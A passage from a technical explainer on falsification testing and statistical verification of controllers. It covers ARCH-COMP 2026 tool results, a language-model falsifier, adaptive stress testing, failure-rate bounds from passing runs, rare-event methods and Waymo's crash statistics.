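
### The 2026 competition

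Developers of these tools compare them every year in the ARCH-COMP competition. The *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for eight tools and for random sampling. The benchmarks include the car with the gearbox, a fuel controller, a neural network that positions a levitating magnet, five cars chasing one another, ground-collision avoidance for an F-16, a steam condenser, a pacemaker and five synthetic models. Each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt.

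The competition has two input formats. In the free format, each team chooses how to describe its input signals, within the permitted ranges. In the fixed format, all teams use signals that stay constant between prescribed times. The table shows how many of the ten attempts at AT1 found a counterexample and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations in the successful attempts.

| Tool | Search method | Free format | Fixed format |
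|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Random sampling | 0 | 0 |
| ATheNA | Simulated annealing with hand-made guides | 0 | 0 |
| ARIsTEO | Surrogate model | 0 | 0 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo (ConBO-LS) | Bayesian optimisation | 0 | 5 (1,131.7) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo (Part-X) | Repeated splitting of the input space, with local models | 10 (34.9) | 10 (30.5) |
| ForeSee | Tree search over the parts of the formula | 8 (472.6) | 8 (472.6) |
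| FalCAuN | Automata learning | 10 (448.0) | No entry |
| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | No separate entry | 10 (30.7) |
| GLLMPro | Language model | No entry | 10 (1.0) |

Random sampling ran 15,000 simulations in each format without finding a counterexample, although full throttle is the first input a driver would try. AT1 largely tests how readily a method tries extreme inputs. This table therefore can't support a general ranking of the methods, and Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner even on the full results. Some entries are also not directly comparable. ConBO-LS had to share one budget of 1,500 simulations among all ten requirements on the car, which puts it at a disadvantage on any single one.

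ATheNA's results are not purely black-box, because its team reverse-engineered the model and then wrote a guide for each requirement. The search minimises a weighted average of the guide and the robustness. For AT1, the guide correctly favours high throttle and low braking and counts for 60% of the score, but ATheNA still found no failing run in 20 attempts. For AT51, one of the gear requirements, robustness has no weight, and the guide steers the first three throttle values towards 35%, 0% and 50%. A tester who couldn't see inside the controller could not have written that guide. With it, ATheNA found a failing run in five of ten attempts in the free format, compared with one for random sampling.

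Several other teams also adjusted their tools to the benchmarks. The team behind FlexiFal, which uses decision trees as surrogates, chose the size of its initial data set by trial and error, aiming for the smallest one that still led to a counterexample. This is reasonable in a competition where the problems are known in advance. On a new system, the tester would have to run the trial-and-error simulations too, so the simulation counts probably understate how many the tools would need.

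The counterexamples are more trustworthy than the counts. The teams ran their tools on their own computers and submitted the failing inputs. Khandait then checked whether each input was within the permitted range and violated the requirement. He is also on the Ψ-TaLiRo team, though its entries were the previous year's. The checking program does not yet cover the F-16 or the synthetic models.

The check did not confirm counterexamples that FalCAuN reported for CC4, a requirement on the gap between two of the chasing cars. FalCAuN evaluates formulas only at discrete points in time, so it can miss a moment in between when the requirement is satisfied. The check also rejected inputs from ARIsTEO because the throttle was at exactly 61.2 degrees, and the rules require less than that. The real inputs were slightly below the limit, but exporting them to a file rounded them up.

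### When robustness is a poor guide

These search methods work best if robustness falls steadily as the search gets closer to a failure. Two features of real requirements can prevent this. The first is a difference in scale between signals.

The requirement AT6a reads: if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, then the speed stays below 35 for the first four. A counterexample has to keep the engine slow and still go fast early on. By the rules of the first section, the robustness is

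max( highest engine speed − 3,000, 35 − highest early car speed ).

Suppose that in one run the engine peaks at 3,400 and the car reaches 30 within four seconds. The two terms are 400 and 5, and the robustness is the larger, 400. If the next input gets the car to 36 with the same engine peak, the second term falls to −1, but the robustness is still 400. Because engine speed runs into the thousands and car speed only into the tens, progress on car speed doesn't change the robustness until the engine is within a few revolutions of its limit.

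Dividing each signal by its range would help, but Corso and colleagues point out that the tester may not know the ranges in advance. ForeSee avoids comparing the terms by using Monte Carlo tree search to choose which part of the formula to work on, then minimising the robustness of that part alone. In the fixed format, ForeSee needed on average 108, 252 and 149 simulations for AT6a and two similar requirements, compared with 157, 472 and 327 for random sampling and 34, 53 and 35 for CRLFal. CRLFal's reward at each step reflects how much the car's current behaviour contributes to a violation, so the opponent gets feedback during the run instead of a single score at the end.

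The other problem is plateaus, regions where changing the input doesn't change the robustness. They are typical of signals with only a few possible values. AT51 requires that whenever the car shifts into first gear, it stays there for at least 2.5 seconds. Suppose the formula treats any gear value between 0.5 and 1.5 as first gear. The margin is then 0.5 in first gear and −0.5 in second. A run in which the car leaves first gear after 2.6 seconds has the same robustness as one in which it leaves after 20 seconds, so a search guided only by robustness won't favor the first run, even though it is very nearly a counterexample.

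The competition results fit this explanation. In the fixed format, random sampling found a counterexample to AT51 after 20.5 simulations on average. Five of the eight guided searches needed more: ForeSee (34.0), GLLMPro (36.4), CRLFal (40.7), FlexiFal (77.5) and ATheNA (85.9). The other three, ConBO-LS (10.1), Part-X (13.3) and ARIsTEO (13.5), needed fewer. In the free format, random sampling succeeded in only one of ten attempts. It probably does better in the fixed format because signals there jump from one value to the next, and a sudden change of throttle makes the gearbox shift.

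### A language model as falsifier

A search algorithm that receives ten numbers and a score must find by trial and error that more throttle means more speed. In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published a falsifier in which a language model chooses the next input. The prompt contains the formula, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the ten most recent runs. For each run, it lists the robustness, some output values, and the moment that determined the robustness. After the near miss on AT1, for instance, the prompt shows that the robustness of 0.42 came from a speed of 119.6 at 20 seconds.

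Their main experiment used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini on 21 competition requirements in the free format. Ranked by success rate and then by mean number of simulations, the language model came first on 14 of them, including two ties, against the best tools of the 2025 competition. On six requirements, including AT1, it found a counterexample on the first simulation in all ten attempts. It achieved these results even though the authors capped it at 100 simulations to save money, while the other tools had 1,500.

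The model found no failing runs for four requirements. Two were AT51 and its counterpart for fourth gear, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues blame the plateaus for these two results. The other two concerned the magnet and the steam condenser. The model succeeded on another magnet requirement in one attempt out of ten, after 97 simulations, while random sampling succeeded every time and needed 38.6 simulations on average.

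Much of the advantage comes from meaningful names. In a separate test with a smaller model, the prompt for AT1 listed the inputs only by number and left out the formula. The model needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one of ten attempts. Once the prompt included the formula and the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed", the model succeeded every time, after 1.4 simulations on average. On one requirement for the chasing cars, however, the success rate fell from ten out of ten to five out of ten when the prompt included the names and the formula.

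This comparison doesn't show whether the language model's results come from reasoning about cars or from having seen the benchmark in training. The car model has been public since 2015, and its signal names could prompt recall as easily as inference. In a published reasoning trace, a third, openly available language model appears to infer that exceeding the speed limit takes high throttle and low brake. Either way, testers should expect language models to help less with systems that have uninformative signal names or failures that don't follow from common sense. GLLMPro, the language-model entrant in the 2026 competition, needed an average of 161 simulations for the fourth-gear requirement in the fixed format, compared with 48 for random sampling.

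Counting simulations also leaves out the time spent choosing them. With gpt-5-mini, each pass through the loop took 82 seconds on the car model. That hardly matters if a simulation takes an hour, but with a fast simulator, running thousands of random inputs would often be quicker.

### Reaching a goal, and searching over whole environments

Tree searches such as RRT extend a run step by step and check the requirement after each extension. This works well for "avoid" requirements. The delivery robot starts clear of obstacles, the search adds one disturbance after another, and the first loss of clearance violates the requirement. Elimelech and colleagues point out that the method does not suit "reach" requirements, because every run begins with the robot away from its goal. The search cannot stop and report a failure just because a partial run has not yet reached the goal.

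If the requirement has a deadline, adding a clock to the state lets the tree grow towards states where 30 seconds have passed and the robot has not arrived, but it does little to help the search distinguish a robot that is stuck from one that is on its way. Both get closer to the 30-second mark simply because time passes.

Planning methods of this kind also rely on disturbances during the run, such as a push or a gust of wind. Many failures of a delivery robot would instead depend on how the corridor was arranged beforehand. Elimelech and colleagues therefore search over whole environments, an approach they call meta-planning. Each node of their search tree contains an environment and the controller's complete run in it. To extend the tree, the search picks a node, moves or replaces some of the obstacles, and simulates again. Because each run is complete, the search can evaluate any requirement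 on it, including one about arrival.

The new simulation can reuse the start of the previous one. If a box at the far end of a corridor is moved, the robot behaves exactly as before until its sensors pick up the difference. The search finds the first moment at which the sensor reading would change, restores the simulator to its state at that moment, and simulates only the rest.

The method chooses a node for each extension. Sometimes it picks the node whose run came closest to a failure. At other times it draws a random environment and picks the node most similar to it, which keeps the search from concentrating on a single near miss.

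Elimelech and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car whose neural-network controller uses lidar to steer along a winding track. The search had to place three small round obstacles so that the car would crash. Each algorithm made 20 attempts on each of three tracks. The table gives the average number of environments tested before the first crash, with the average number of simulated control steps in brackets.

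| Search method | Short track | Medium track | Long track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 84 (3,009) | 182 (11,564) | 240 (21,726) |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 (3,457) | 193 (12,586) | 211 (19,357) |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 (2,199) | 123 (7,901) | 156 (14,411) |
| Meta-planning, random tree without domain knowledge | 117 (3,731) | 135 (7,192) | 195 (14,547) |
| Meta-planning, simplified RRT | 57 (1,766) | 96 (4,703) | 110 (7,518) |

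On the long track, the simplified RRT needed about a third as many control steps as random sampling and about half as many as Bayesian optimisation. Most of the reduction relative to random sampling came from testing fewer environments, as the number of control steps per environment fell only from about 91 to 68. On the short track, the genetic algorithm and the RRT did worse than random sampling, presumably because crashes were common enough there that guiding the search offered little benefit.

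The experiment covers one controller in one fairly simple simulator, and Bayesian optimisation ran with a software package's default settings. The experiment also did not test the argument about "reach". The car's formal requirement includes arriving at the end of the track, but the search looked only for crashes and measured closeness to failure by the distance to a collision. A search for layouts in which the car stops halfway would need a different measure, and this experiment does not show how well such a search would do.

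### Adaptive stress testing

The searches described so far treat all failures alike, however likely they are. A delivery robot might hit a porter only when three people jump in front of it at once, or it might hit any porter who turns round in a doorway. An engineer would want to know about the doorway failure first because it is more likely to happen. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, which requires a probability model of the disturbances.

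As Corso and colleagues describe it, the method scores a run by adding the logarithm of each disturbance's probability at each step, so a rare disturbance lowers the score more than a common one. A run that ends without a failure also receives a large penalty. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure gets the best possible score. For example, a failure that takes a single 1-in-1,000 event scores −6.9, which is higher than the −9.2 for a failure that takes two independent 1-in-100 events.

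Ritchie Lee and his co-workers developed the method for aircraft collision avoidance and applied it to a prototype system in simulated encounters. The failure here is a near mid-air collision, which Corso and colleagues define as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Such events are rare in a good system, so most runs of a plain random simulation would be uneventful. Lee's group instead used Monte Carlo tree search to choose seeds for the simulator's random number generator, and the simulator draws the disturbances from its own probability model. The search can therefore treat the simulator as a black box, as long as the same seeds always reproduce the same run.

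The results depend on how accurate the probability model is. If the model underestimates how often other pilots turn suddenly, the search will rank the resulting failures too low. The probability of the most likely failing run is also different from the total probability of failure, because a million unlikely failures can together be far more probable than a single fairly likely one.

### When the search finds nothing

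The competition's steam condenser has a neural-network controller and must keep its pressure between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a run. In 2026 no entrant found a counterexample, though random sampling alone ran 15,000 simulations in each format. Part-X, which also estimates the share of inputs that fail, gave an upper limit of zero on that share in the free format, to the precision reported.

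Yet the requirement can fail. In 2025, FReaK found a counterexample on the same benchmark in all ten of its attempts, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and someone who saw only that year's results might have thought the controller was safe. The failed searches showed only that these tools, with these settings and budgets, missed a failure that another tool found easily.

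A controller that survives 1,500 attempts to break it may still fail more than once in 1,500 runs, because the number of attempts needed to find a failure depends on how the search chooses environments. With the same controller and long track, the average number of environments before the car's first crash was 240 with random sampling, 156 with Bayesian optimisation and 110 with the simplified RRT. Only the figure for random sampling can be read directly as a frequency, meaning that roughly one in 240 layouts makes the car crash if the obstacles are placed uniformly at random.

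The share of runs that fail in a guided search can overstate or understate how often the system would fail in use. A successful search concentrates on dangerous situations, so it finds failures far more often than they would occur in use. But a search that gets stuck may run 1,500 simulations of small variations on one harmless near miss and leave most of the input space unexplored. To calculate a failure probability from the results, the tester would have to know how likely the search was to choose each input and how likely that input is in use.

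## What can be concluded when every run passes?

When the delivery robot passes every run, its tester can draw conclusions about how often it would fail only if the runs came from a known distribution and each one really tested the requirement.

### Passes that test nothing

Suppose a car must stop within 2 seconds whenever a pedestrian steps out. If no pedestrian steps out during a run, the car satisfies this rule even if its brakes are broken. Such a run is a vacuous pass, meaning that it satisfies a conditional requirement only because the condition never arose.

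Robustness does not reveal the problem. Let y be how far the nearest pedestrian has come into the car's lane, in metres, with negative values for someone still outside it. Let v be the car's speed in metres per second, and count anything up to 0.1 as stopped. For a run of 30 seconds the rule is

*always(0..28) (if y ≥ 0 then eventually(0..2) (v ≤ 0.1)).*

"If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the robustness of the part in brackets is the larger of −y and the highest value of 0.1 − v in the next 2 seconds. If no pedestrian comes within 3 m of the lane, the run scores at least 3. If somebody steps out and the car stops perfectly, the run scores at most 0.1, because the speed can't fall below zero. The run that tested nothing gets the better score. (A falsifier does benefit from this, since lowering the robustness means moving the pedestrian towards the lane.)

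Testers can fix this by recording with each pass whether the condition arose. A tester who reports 299 passes for this rule should also report in how many of those runs a pedestrian stepped out.

### From passes to a failure rate

Corso and colleagues define the failure probability as the expected share of failing runs under a model of the disturbances. They consider it important for acceptance and certification. For the delivery robot, the model might describe the trolley positions, walking speeds and floor conditions that the hospital expects in a normal month. The tester draws each run's situation at random from this model, independently of the other runs.

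Let p be the probability that such a run fails. The probability that n runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, 299 passes in a row would have a probability of 0.99^299 = 4.95%, and if p were larger they would be less likely still. A tester who sees 299 passes can therefore reject every failure rate of 1% or more at the 95% confidence level. In general the tester needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

passes, which is 299 for a failure rate below 1% and 2,995 for one below 0.1%. With runs of 30 seconds, that is two and a half hours of testing in the first case and 25 hours in the second. For small p, the formula comes to about 3/p. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take almost three million runs, or nearly three years.

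The 95% means that if testers applied the method to many robots that fail at least 1% of the time, at most 5% of those robots would pass all 299 runs. A robot that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on what share of the robots were bad before testing. The method can also reject good robots. One that fails once in a thousand runs has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299.

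The calculation needs no limit on the number of internal states and no Lipschitz constant, and it works for a controller that acts randomly. The number of runs doesn't grow with the number of parameters either, whereas the grid from the section on finite testing needed nearly ten million runs for ten parameters. However, the conclusion is weaker. The combination lock from the same section fails on one series of inputs out of 1,048,576, so a tester who tries 2,995 random series has a 99.7% chance of seeing every run pass. The tester would be correct to conclude that the lock fails on fewer than 0.1% of series, but that doesn't rule out a failure caused by somebody who knows the combination and enters it deliberately.

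Vacuous passes also weaken the conclusion. Suppose a pedestrian stepped out in only 20 of the 299 runs. The overall failure rate is still below 1% as long as pedestrians step out equally rarely in use. But only those 20 runs test whether the car stops when somebody steps out, and 20 passes support only a failure rate below 14% in that situation.

### Some failures, and stopping early

In 1934, Clopper and Pearson extended the calculation to cases where some runs fail. If k of n runs fail, the upper limit on p is the value at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is 5%. The table gives the number of runs a tester needs at 95% confidence.

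| Failures seen | Runs needed for a rate below 1% | Runs needed for a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

A tester has to choose the number of runs beforehand. Suppose a tester plans 299 runs, sees one failure, and continues to 473 to try to meet the second row instead. A robot with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 4.95% chance of passing all of the first 299 runs, and a 2.6% chance of failing once in those runs and never in the next 174. Its total chance of passing is therefore 7.6%, so the true confidence is about 92%, and each further extension lowers it.

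Sequential tests allow early stopping without this error. In Abraham Wald's version, from the 1940s, the tester picks a good (acceptable) failure rate and a bad (unacceptable) one, then keeps a running score of how much better the results fit the bad rate than the good one. With a good rate of 0.1% and a bad rate of 1%, a failure is ten times as likely under the bad rate, so each failure adds ln 10 ≈ 2.30 to the score. Each pass subtracts about 0.009. For error rates of about 5% in both directions, the tester accepts the robot when the score falls to −2.94 and rejects it when the score reaches +2.94.

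A robot that never fails is accepted after 326 runs. Each failure adds about 254 to the number of passes required, and a second failure within the first 185 runs leads to rejection. A bad robot is usually rejected long before a test with a fixed number of runs would end, which matters if every run needs a real machine and a cleared corridor.

Statistical model checking applies such methods to temporal-logic requirements. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) describes it as a lightweight alternative to probabilistic model checking, which takes much more computation. It works on black-box systems because the tester only needs to sample runs.

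### What the margin adds

So far we have used only whether each run passed or failed. If we also use the robustness values, we can make a stronger statement about the next run with a method called conformal prediction.

Suppose the delivery robot has made 99 runs, the lowest robustness among them was 0.08 m, and the next run comes from the same distribution. Each of the 100 runs was equally likely beforehand to be the worst, so the chance that the next run is worse than all the others is at most 1 in 100. The next run will therefore be at least as robust as the worst of the 99 with a probability of at least 99%. This argument holds whatever the shape of the distribution, provided that the runs were equally likely to occur in any order.

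The 99% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the tester might have obtained, as well as over the next run. Once the tester has a particular set, the share of future runs that will fall below 0.08 m is fixed. The chance of obtaining a set for which this share is more than 1% is 0.99^99, or 37%. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the share is below 1% still needs 299 runs. After 99 runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that the share is below 3%.

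The margin distinguishes a robot that clears every obstacle by a millimetre from one that clears them by 8 cm, which a bound on failures alone would not do. If the tester later learns that the position sensor can be wrong by 5 cm, a worst margin of 8 cm can cover the error. When some runs fail, the method still bounds how badly the next run is likely to violate the requirement.

However, a large margin does not lower the bound on the failure rate. If 299 runs all pass by at least half a metre, failures are probably much rarer than 1%, provided the robustness varies smoothly. But a robot that drives perfectly except when a particular reflection blinds its sensor could give the same results. To get a tighter bound from the margins, the tester has to assume something about the part of the distribution that the runs didn't reach.

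### A bound from the worst simulated case

Akella, Rosolia and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization*, make such assumptions explicitly. Their method, developed at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), searches a simulator for the environment with the lowest robustness and then checks whether the margin there exceeds the simulator's error. It uses three quantities:

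- h* is the lowest robustness that the simulated system has in any permitted environment.
- ε is a limit on the simulator's error. In every environment, the real run must stay within ε of the simulated one throughout, with a probability of at least 1 − λ.
- L is a Lipschitz constant. If two runs are never more than ε apart, their robustness differs by at most Lε.

If h* ≥ Lε, the real system satisfies the requirement with probability at least 1 − λ in every permitted environment, because when the simulator's error stays within ε, the real robustness is at least h* − Lε, which is not negative. This bound covers even environments that rarely occur, whereas the bound from 299 passes is an average over environments.

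The theorem applies to requirements that a single condition always holds or eventually holds, so the delivery robot's requirement would have to be split in two. Akella and colleagues prove that a suitable L always exists for such requirements. This L relates the robustness to the recorded run, and is different from the unknown constant that relates the robustness to the situation.

They tried the method on a Segway, a two-wheeled machine that balances itself, whose controller steers it to a goal among obstacles. The requirement was that it never tilt by 0.7 radians or more. Each environment consisted of two goals on a 5 × 5 grid and the time when the second replaced the first. After about 125 simulations, Bayesian optimisation settled on a worst robustness of 0.225. They also compared 300 real runs with simulations of the same situations, and concluded that the error stayed within 0.125 in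 at least 95% of cases. Since L was 1 and 0.225 is more than 0.125, they claimed that the Segway meets its requirement with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the goals. The real Segway also stayed within the tilt limit in seven further runs under the worst conditions they had found.

Several steps in this argument are less well supported than the theorem. Akella and colleagues assume that the search found the true minimum because their algorithm converges in expectation. They also take the 95% directly from the 300 comparisons, without a confidence level. If 15 of the 300 errors were above 0.125, the Clopper-Pearson method would support a probability of only about 92%. The comparisons also pool different situations, while the theorem needs the error limit to hold in each one. On their own, the seven successful runs support only a failure rate below 35%.

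The error measure is also puzzling because, as printed, it adds up squared differences without taking a square root. A value of 0.125 would then allow a difference in tilt of about 0.35 radians, more than the margin of 0.225, and the claim would fail. Presumably the root is missing only from the text.

*Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) addresses the first weakness with a variant of Bayesian optimisation that bounds the optimum to within a chosen tolerance, with at least a stated probability. The final guarantee therefore no longer depends on finding the exact worst case.

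### When a search chose the runs

The formula does not apply to a falsifier's runs, because each input depends on earlier results, so the runs are not independent, and the inputs are not drawn from the distribution that the robot will meet in use. A search of 1,500 runs that finds no failure therefore does not justify the formula's bound of 0.2% on the failure rate.

The failure rate bound applies to the random baseline in the falsification competition. The baseline's 15,000 passes on the steam condenser in the fixed format support a failure rate below 0.02% for inputs drawn in the same way. FReaK's counterexample from 2025 is consistent with this bound, because a failure can be rare under random inputs and still easy to find by searching.

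Part-X was the only tool in the 2026 competition to report probabilistic guarantees. These guarantees are 95% confidence limits on the share of the input space where the system fails. That share equals the probability of failure only if all inputs are equally likely in use.

Some of the limits look wrong. For AT52, the second-gear counterpart of AT51, Part-X found failures in all ten attempts in the fixed format, but its upper limit on the failing share was zero to the precision reported. Random sampling needed only 74 simulations on average to find a failure, so the share must be near 1.3%. The limits were also zero for a combined requirement on the chasing cars, even though Part-X had found failures there. The method assumes that robustness is locally continuous, so the plateaus and jumps of gear requirements may explain the AT52 result. Khandait and colleagues print the limits but do not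 analyse them in depth.

A tester who knows how likely each situation was to be chosen can correct for the choice. The method is called importance sampling. Each failing run counts not as 1 but as the weight

(probability of the situation in use) / (probability with which the tester chose it),

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

Suppose the hospital's floor is wet on 1% of journeys, and the tester makes it wet on half of 1,000 runs. The robot fails on 40 of the 500 wet runs and on none of the dry ones. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.08%. Counting failures without weighting them would have given 4%. The tester would have needed about 50,000 runs to see 40 failures if the floor had been wet on only 1% of them.

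The estimate of 0.08% can be falsely reassuring because it takes the failure rate on dry floors to be zero. The 500 dry passes support only the claim that this rate is below 0.6%, and 99% of journeys are on dry floors. Importance sampling gives precise estimates for the failures that the tester suspected, but little information about others. If the tester never chooses a situation that occurs in use, weighting the results cannot correct for the omission. The tester also cannot calculate weights for a search that always picks the input with the best predicted score, because such a search has no probability of choosing each input.

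### A rare-event study on simulated robots

In *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis*, Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023) point out that a badly chosen sampling distribution can make an estimate less precise than plain random sampling would. They instead use multilevel splitting, which approaches a rare failure in steps that are each fairly likely.

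The method starts with random runs and finds a robustness threshold that about half of them fall below. It then generates new runs below this threshold, finds a lower threshold that half of these fall below, and continues until the threshold reaches zero. Multiplying the fractions of runs that fall below each threshold gives the failure probability. A failure with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten steps, since 2^10 is 1,024. To generate a new run below a threshold, the method mixes the random noise from a run already below it with fresh noise, and looks for a mixture that keeps the new run below the threshold.

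Scher and colleagues tried this on STL requirements for two simulated machines. One was a car with a neural-network controller that drives among merging traffic, with noise on its 240 lidar beams at each of 200 steps. The other was a small plane that has to land on a wire. They chose failures common enough that they could check the results with plain random sampling. The table gives the estimated failure probabilities, with the number of simulations in brackets.

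| System | Source of randomness | Multilevel splitting | Plain random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Lidar noise | 0.5% (13,449) | 0.4 ± 0.05% (13,449) |
| Plane | Starting position | 0.85% (8,880) | 0.60 ± 0.08% (8,880) |
| Plane | Actuator noise | 0.026% (18,189) | 0.13 ± 0.02% (50,000) |

The first two estimates are somewhat too high, which errs on the side of caution. The third is too low by a factor of five. Random sampling gave 0.13%, or about 65 failures in 50,000 runs, whereas a rate of 0.026% would give 13, so chance can't explain the difference. The study derives an error bound, under which an estimate from ten steps of 250 samples each has at most a 0.25% chance of being more than twice the true value. But this bound is for linear systems, and it doesn't limit underestimates, which a safety assessor would worry about.

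The method also requires the probability distribution of the noise, and Scher and colleagues leave open how to obtain it. On present evidence, splitting is a good way to produce many different failing runs, but the failure probabilities it estimates for nonlinear machines need an independent check, which becomes impossible when failures are truly rare.

### Very rare failures

Aviation engineers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no feasible amount of testing can establish a rate that low for software. If failures occur at a constant rate r per hour, the probability of none in T hours is exp(−rT), so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below r takes about 3/r hours without a failure. For one failure in a billion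 hours, that is about 342,000 years of testing, or about 342 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

Engineers duplicate parts to make hardware more reliable than any single part. Using separately written programs the same way relies on their failures being independent, which Butler and Finelli argued nobody can test. If the failures are independent, two programs that each fail once in 40,000 hours will both fail in the same hour less than once in a billion hours. Joint failures that rare can't be observed often enough to measure their rate.

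In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before putting the vehicles on the market.

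Ten years later, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has almost covered the first of these distances. It reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Most of this was commercial service rather than testing before launch, so the record doesn't contradict Kalra and Paddock. It also doesn't settle the question about deaths, because the 275 million miles must be free of fatal crashes and Waymo's headline figures combine fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes. A single death would raise the required distance to 435 million miles.

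The mileage is much more informative about less severe crashes, because human drivers have many more of them. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes, a difference of 841. The 82% figure implies about 185 crashes against an expected 1,026 or so, so chance explains little of the difference.

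The second comparison rests on very few events. By the end of March, after a total of 220 million miles, Waymo counted 47 fewer serious crashes, a reduction of 94%. That means about 3 crashes instead of 50. Three events are compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be as low as 82% or as high as 99%, even if the figure for human drivers were exact.

These are the company's own calculations, but outside reviewers have examined earlier ones. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, a peer-reviewed study of 56 million driverless miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. Quartz (2026) reports that the research includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re. It also reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped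 in advance.

That objection limits where the result applies more than it casts doubt on the result. About 90% of the miles up to March came from Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo uses benchmarks for human drivers on surface streets, not freeways. Within those limits, the record is strong evidence that the cars crash less often than people do, but it doesn't establish how they would behave in a Denver snowstorm.

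### Adding what one already believes

Bayesian methods can include knowledge that a bound based on passes alone leaves out, such as how the developer designed the controller or how similar machines have performed. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. Choosing the prior is difficult because it can determine the answer when failures are rare and there are few runs.

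Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs that can be defended. It then uses the prior that fits these beliefs and gives the most pessimistic conclusion. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) described this approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied it to road testing in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

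In a simple case, the assessor believes with probability θ that the controller never fails in the intended conditions, and says nothing more. The tester wants to know whether the failure rate is at most b. The most pessimistic prior puts the remaining probability, 1 − θ, just above b, because among the unacceptable rates this is the one that produces passes most easily. After n passes, the probability that the rate is at most b is then at least

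θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n).

For a failure rate of 1% and a final probability of 95%, an assessor who starts with a 50% probability that the controller is good enough (θ = 50%) needs 293 passes, close to the 299 of the classical method. With θ = 90% the assessor needs 75 passes, and with θ = 10%, 512. Unlike the classical 95%, this 95% is the probability that the controller is good enough, but only for someone who accepts the starting value of θ.

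This dependence on θ is the main weakness. Raising θ from 50% to 90% saves 218 runs, but it is hard to see what could justify a 90% belief that a large neural network never fails. The worst-case prior may be conservative about everything the assessor leaves open, but it uses the stated belief without adjustment.

The method can also be too pessimistic to be useful. Suppose the assessor starts with a 90% belief that the failure rate is at most 1%, instead of a belief that the system is perfect. The worst prior then puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1% and 10% just above it. Test results can't distinguish between these two rates, so even a million passes would leave the assessor's belief at 90%. Nobody holds such a prior, and the usual remedy is to state further beliefs, each of which needs its own justification.

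A third criticism is that the test runs may not be independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2023) extended the worst-case reasoning to cover this doubt and found that simply assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

### What voids the numbers

All the bounds based on random runs assume that the distribution of test conditions matches the distribution of conditions in use. The robot in the earlier example fails on 8% of wet floors and never on dry ones. If floors are wet on 1% of test runs, its failure rate in testing is 0.08%. In a hospital where floors are wet on 20% of journeys, the same robot's failure rate is 1.6%, twenty times as high.

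A tester can allow for a limited mismatch between testing and use. If no event's probability differs by more than δ between the two, the failure rate in use is at most δ higher than the rate in testing. A 1% bound on the failure rate becomes 6% if δ is 5%. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) develops the same idea for predictions of robustness. The limit on the mismatch is a further assumption, and even a small δ can be much larger than a bound that took thousands of runs to obtain.

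Dependence between runs can weaken the evidence without being obvious. Suppose a tester sets up ten corridor layouts and drives the robot through each about thirty times, for a total of 299 passes. If the layout alone decides whether the robot fails, these runs amount to only ten independent tests, which support a failure rate below 26% rather than below 1%. With a deterministic controller in a deterministic simulator, repeating the same run 299 times provides no more evidence than running it once.

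Finally, the bounds apply only to the controller that produced the runs. After a software update, the old runs count only if the tester assumes that the new version is no worse, and retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in situations the developer didn't intend to affect. Strictly, even fixing a bug after a failed test means starting again from zero. This is a severe restriction for a fleet that receives regular updates. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that rate, one version of the software would have to stay unchanged for more than 16 months to collect 275 million miles.

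## Do results from simulation hold for the real machine?

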